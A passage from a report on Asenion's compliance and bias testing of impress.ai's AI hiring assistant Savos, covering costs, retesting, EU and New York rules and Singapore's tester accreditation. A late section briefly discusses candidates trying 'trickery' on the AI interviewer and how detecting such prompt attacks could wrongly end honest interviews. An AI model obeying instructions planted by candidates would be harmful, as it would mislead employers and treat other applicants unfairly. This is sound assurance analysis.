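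Stopping early also makes the pass rate misleading. Thirty-nine passes out of 40 is 97.5%, which would meet a 95% threshold even though the category had failed its hard gate. Asenion could have recorded the hard-gate failure immediately and still finished the planned tests, which would have given impress.ai a failure rate and more examples to fix.

### The cost, and the missing test interface

The two companies met weekly for four months and estimated their working time as follows.

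| Work | impress.ai | Asenion |
|---|---|---|
| Setup and connecting the systems | 30 hours | 40 hours |
| Generating test data and results | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Validation, review and meetings | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Reports and submissions | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 120 hours |

The project took 220 hours, or about five and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. That is modest for a product that helps decide who gets a job, though the case study gives no prices. It is also a lot of human work for automated compliance. Asenion's team included a data scientist, an engineer, a governance specialist and advisers on ethics and compliance.

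Setup took nearly a third of the time, partly because impress.ai had not built the features for outside testing. The core feature had no API, an interface that lets other programs use it, so the testers could reach it only by logging in to a session and had to write extra code to hold conversations with it. They also struggled to restart conversations consistently. This could affect the statistics as well as the schedule, because anything ScaleScreen retains from one test can influence the next.

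The main advice from the project was to design for testability from the start. In *Savos Featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Case Studies*, impress.ai compares this to security, which software companies also learned to build in early. In practice, a developer would provide a test interface, a reliable way to reset the conversation, and logs that show how the system reached each decision. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), advises testers to reach a system the way its users do, with the same filters, tools and memory. A test interface that bypassed ScaleScreen's filters would not test the product people use.

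### From one test to continuous assurance

Asenion also sells "continuous AI assurance". The plan for Savos is to reuse the connection, prompts and reporting templates when the product changes. New models would have to pass risk gates before going live, and the tests could eventually run as part of the normal software release process. Repeat runs should cost less because the companies have already done most of the setup.

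IMDA recommends retesting on a regular schedule, after user feedback reveals a gap, and after significant changes to the model, its instructions, the features or the connected systems. Savos ran partly on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so replacing that model should trigger a full retest. A recruiter's new Talent Lens instruction should trigger a bias test, at least when it will influence who gets an interview. A move into a country with different groups or laws should trigger one too. Testers should also recheck the judge's error rates when the model changes, because rates measured on one model's replies may not hold for another's.

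For scheduled reviews, IMDA suggests a smaller set of the original prompts, which is a reasonable way to catch a large deterioration. If the failure rate rises to 5%, 50 independent prompts have a 92% chance of producing at least one failure. If it rises only to 1%, the chance is 39%, so passing this quick check is not enough to support the original claim again. The set also needs new prompts to remain a fair test, because developers will have fixed the failures that the old ones exposed.

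The published accounts contain no evidence of a later run. They also omit the original run's impact ratios, pass rates and number of tests, and whether any risk category failed its hard gate. AI Verify Foundation has the participants produce the case study themselves, and both companies had a commercial interest in how it read. The companies could publish the date, the version of Savos, the number of independent tests and the failures for each run without revealing any of the prompts.

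## What vendor testing can do for auditors and regulators

A company that sells hiring software may show a customer a test report, a bias audit, an ISO certificate and a European declaration of conformity. Different people produce these documents, and each covers something different, though any of them can look like official approval.

| Activity | Who performs it | What it examines | What it establishes |
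|---|---|---|---|
| Technical test | A testing firm such as Asenion, usually working for the company that sells or uses the tool | One version of an application, against risks the companies chose | How that version behaved in those tests |
| Bias audit under Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined | The tool's impact ratios, which an employer must publish before using it |
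| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A certification body | How an organisation manages its AI | That the management system met the standard when the auditors examined it |
| Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | For hiring systems, the provider itself | A high-risk system, its documentation and the provider's quality management | The basis for the provider's formal declaration that the system meets the Act |

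A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a biased tool, and a good test result for one version is not evidence that the company will test the next.

The European assessment may involve no outsider. The Act borrows its approach from product safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains, and relies on assessing products against technical standards. For hiring systems, Article 43 leaves the assessment to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A testing firm's report has no special legal status under the Act, but it may be the only outside check before the product goes on sale.

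### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European timetable

The European Union has delayed the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this group includes employment systems. A system already on the market by then comes under these duties only if the provider substantially modifies it later. A company that keeps replacing the language model inside its product may soon lose that exemption, and dated records of each version would help show whether it still applies.

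ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not give a company a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. Under such a presumption, authorities treat a company that follows a particular standard as meeting the matching legal requirement unless there is evidence against it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a standard against the Act and, if satisfied, gives it this status by having its reference published in the EU's Official Journal.

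The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its reference appeared in the Official Journal in October, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. ISO/IEC 42001 was kept out of the official set of standards because the EU's AI Office found in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post written when EN 18286 was still a draft.

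An "EN" prefix alone does not give a presumption of conformity. This is easy to get wrong because ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in March, and Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists it with the same prefix as EN 18286.

A certified company still has a head start. BSI describes the two standards as aligned, though EN 18286 deals specifically with quality management for high-risk systems under the Act. But EN 18286 supports a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, on quality management. A company could follow it fully and still have to show that its hiring tool is accurate enough and that its training data are suitable. Tests like Asenion's could supply some of that evidence.

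European law also favors synthetic data more than New York's does. The recent amendments let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as race, to detect and correct bias, but Orrick notes that they must first consider using synthetic or non-sensitive data. New York gives priority to real applicants' records. A company selling in both places may therefore need Asenion's synthetic resumes for European regulators and its own customers' hiring records for New York's.

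### Evidence for an auditor to check

In the Savos case study, Asenion presents itself as supplying evidence for internal governance, external audits and regulatory review. This sensibly describes what a testing firm can offer. A manager can use the evidence to decide whether to release a product, an auditor can check it, and a regulator can ask for it after a complaint.

If Asenion gives an auditor a file listing the score, sex and race of every synthetic candidate, the auditor can recalculate the impact ratios in minutes. It takes longer to check whether the resumes resemble those of real applicants, whether Asenion tested the version employers now use, and whether the file includes every run. DCWP offers little guidance on the first question. It sets no requirements for test data and no threshold for a "statistically significant" audit, leaving both to the auditor.

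New York's rules leave other choices to the auditor too. An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In DCWP's example of a resume-screening tool, Native American or Alaska Native women are the only one of the 14 combined groups with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%, so the auditor could leave that ratio out. The published summary would still have to justify the omission and give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. Software can apply the 2% rule, but the auditor has to decide whether applying it would hide something important.

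### Compliance and safety

The case study states that "compliance does not equal trust & safety." It describes compliance as necessary for assurance but not sufficient for safety in real use, and recommends further testing for risks outside the legal frameworks. This is a notable concession from a company that sells compliance, though the recommendation also gives customers a reason to buy more tests.

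New York's Local Law 144 supports the point that compliance is not sufficient. An employer could meet all its duties under the law while using a tool that invents company policies and leaks personal details, because the required audit does not cover either fault.

The word "necessary" is harder to defend if taken literally. If an employer keeps using a fair tool after its bias audit expires, the employer is breaking the law, but the tool is as fair as it was before. Compliance is necessary for using the tool lawfully, and it gives outsiders a minimum to check. That is probably what the companies meant by a foundation.

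In practice, companies may use up their budget meeting the minimum. According to the case study, money and the risk appetite of whoever is accountable affect what a company tests and how many times. Reports and submissions took nearly a fifth of the working time on the Savos project. Automation could improve safety if companies spent the hours it saved looking for faults that no law covers, but they could also simply keep the savings.

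### What non-technical people decide

Engineers do not usually control that budget, which is one reason to take Lee-Madan's comment on the Singapore pilot seriously. She said that even non-technical stakeholders have to be part of assurance, and added, "That is where the opportunity is as well." AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, which quotes her, lists business leaders, product owners, subject experts, and risk and compliance teams among the people who should be involved. The opportunity is presumably commercial too, since many of these people might buy compliance software.

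Her comment is brief, but the two hiring tests give a good idea of what such people would decide. Recruiters know what a good answer to an interview question looks like, which Fairly AI found hard to define in the Mind test. Lawyers decide which rules apply and how to interpret them. An executive has to set the acceptable failure rate and take responsibility for the remaining risk.

The Savos project also raised the question of what the software should do when it detects "trickery", which the case study describes as a difficult and unsettled problem. Suppose a candidate for a technical job describes writing instructions for language models, and ScaleScreen mistakes an example for an attack. The software could ignore the text, warn the candidate, alert a recruiter or end the interview. Ending the interview protects the system most, but an honest person could lose the job. Engineers can measure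 how often each kind of mistake happens, but the employer has to decide how many honest candidates it is willing to turn away to stop one attacker.

A manager can make that decision only if the report is clear. "The software wrongly ended three of 200 honest interviews" is more useful to a head of recruitment than a risk rating of "medium".

Lee-Madan also belongs to the AI assurance working group at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. The group writes its reports jointly, so they are not good evidence of any one member's views.

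### Singapore's market for testers

One stated aim of Singapore's 2025 pilot was to lay the foundations for "a viable assurance market", according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The organisers accepted only applications that used a language model or a similar model and were in live use or heading for it. Testers had to run technical tests on the whole application instead of reviewing the company's compliance processes. They also had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application.

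By May 2025 the pilot had matched 17 deployers with 16 testers, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. With almost as many testers as deployers, most testers must have worked on only one or two applications. The pilot could therefore produce varied examples, but it was poorly suited to showing whether two testers would reach the same verdict on the same product.

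Some participants wanted that. Yifan Jia of AIDX, a testing firm, called for standards "so that results from different tools and vendors are comparable". Miguel Fernandes of Resaro AI, another tester, said that formal accreditation of firms and their methods could help ensure consistency. Both work for companies that stood to gain from a larger and more trusted market, but buyers have good reason to want the same things.

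The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. It introduces deployers to testers and allows up to three months for testing, with a published case study expected at the end. The sandbox does not give regulatory approval, so impress.ai's participation does not mean Singapore's government has approved Savos.

A minister then announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in May, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), and the AI Verify Foundation named the first five firms on 14 October. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists them as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Asenion is not on the list, but this is weak evidence about its competence, because firms have to apply and applicants are asked to commit to doing business in Singapore.

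To accredit a firm under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, AI Verify Foundation checks the firm's claimed testing skills against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit and reviews its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free, lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing the firm has shown it can do. It does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe. The buyer remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept and for any changes made after the test.

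This provides most of what Fernandes wanted, but Jia's request is harder to meet. Two competent firms can choose different prompts and judges, so one may report a 97% pass rate where the other reports 91%. The foundation could measure this variation by giving every accredited firm the same application with planted faults and comparing what they find. Medical and chemical laboratories already do something similar, called proficiency testing.

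### When the tester is also an adviser

The pilot requires testers to come from outside, which is a weaker requirement than independence. The deployer is usually the tester's customer, and a firm that reports problems may not get the next contract. Asenion also sells software and continuous assurance, so it may have more future business to lose than a firm that does a single test. Nothing suggests that this affected the Savos results, but readers cannot check because the companies have not published them.

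According to the case study, the whole company at impress.ai also took AI training that used Asenion's materials, and then changed how it develops software. Its product plans now describe the risks of certain features and how to reduce them. This may well have improved safety more than the tests did. But if Asenion tests the next version, it will be judging the results of a process it helped shape, which auditors call a self-review threat.

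Under New York's independence rule, an auditor cannot have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot have an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that wants to use the tool, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. An ordinary audit fee presumably does not count as such an interest, since DCWP allows a vendor to commission an audit of its own product. It is less clear whether training the vendor's developers counts as involvement in developing the tool. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, so an employer has to make that judgement itself.

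The case study describes Asenion's work as a "Local Law 144 bias audit". Asenion did the calculation that the law requires, but whether an employer could rely on it would depend on Asenion's independence and on whether the employer had a valid reason to use test data. The case study doesn't indicate that any employer has relied on it, so there is no basis for alleging a breach. A cautious employer in New York would give Asenion's evidence to a separate auditor, along with any hiring records the employer has.

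The rules for ISO certification are stricter about advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars them from also offering consultancy on those systems. They can teach general courses but cannot use them to give a client tailored solutions. A national accreditation body can check that certifiers follow such rules, and the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* announced a scheme for ISO/IEC 42001 from February 2025. The ban on consultancy did not apply to Asenion in the Savos project because it was the tester, not a certifier.

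Singapore's published criteria for accredited testers do not mention independence from the client. The AI Verify Foundation could require testers to disclose any other services they have sold to the client. Testers could then keep giving useful advice, and readers of their reports would know about it.

### Enforcement in New York

Even a well-designed audit rule depends on somebody checking the audits, and New York City has done this badly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings:

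- DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.
- DCWP reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.
- DCWP did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether an employer had broken the law.

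Better software could help with the second of these by reading each published summary and flagging an expired audit, a missing group or a ratio that does not match the selection rates beside it. It would be much less useful for finding employers who should have published an audit and did not. To find them, the department has to learn which companies use such tools and how much weight they give the scores, but a testing firm's evidence usually stays with its client.

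DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to fix its handling of complaints and, where appropriate, to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. An employer with a record of versions, tests and results would be better prepared for these requests than one with only a summary on its website. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law.

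WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that algorithmic decision-making was an early focus for its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The maximum penalty under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year could cost an employer almost $550,000. If the city starts to collect penalties on that scale, employers will have a much stronger reason to pay for the kind of evidence Asenion sells.
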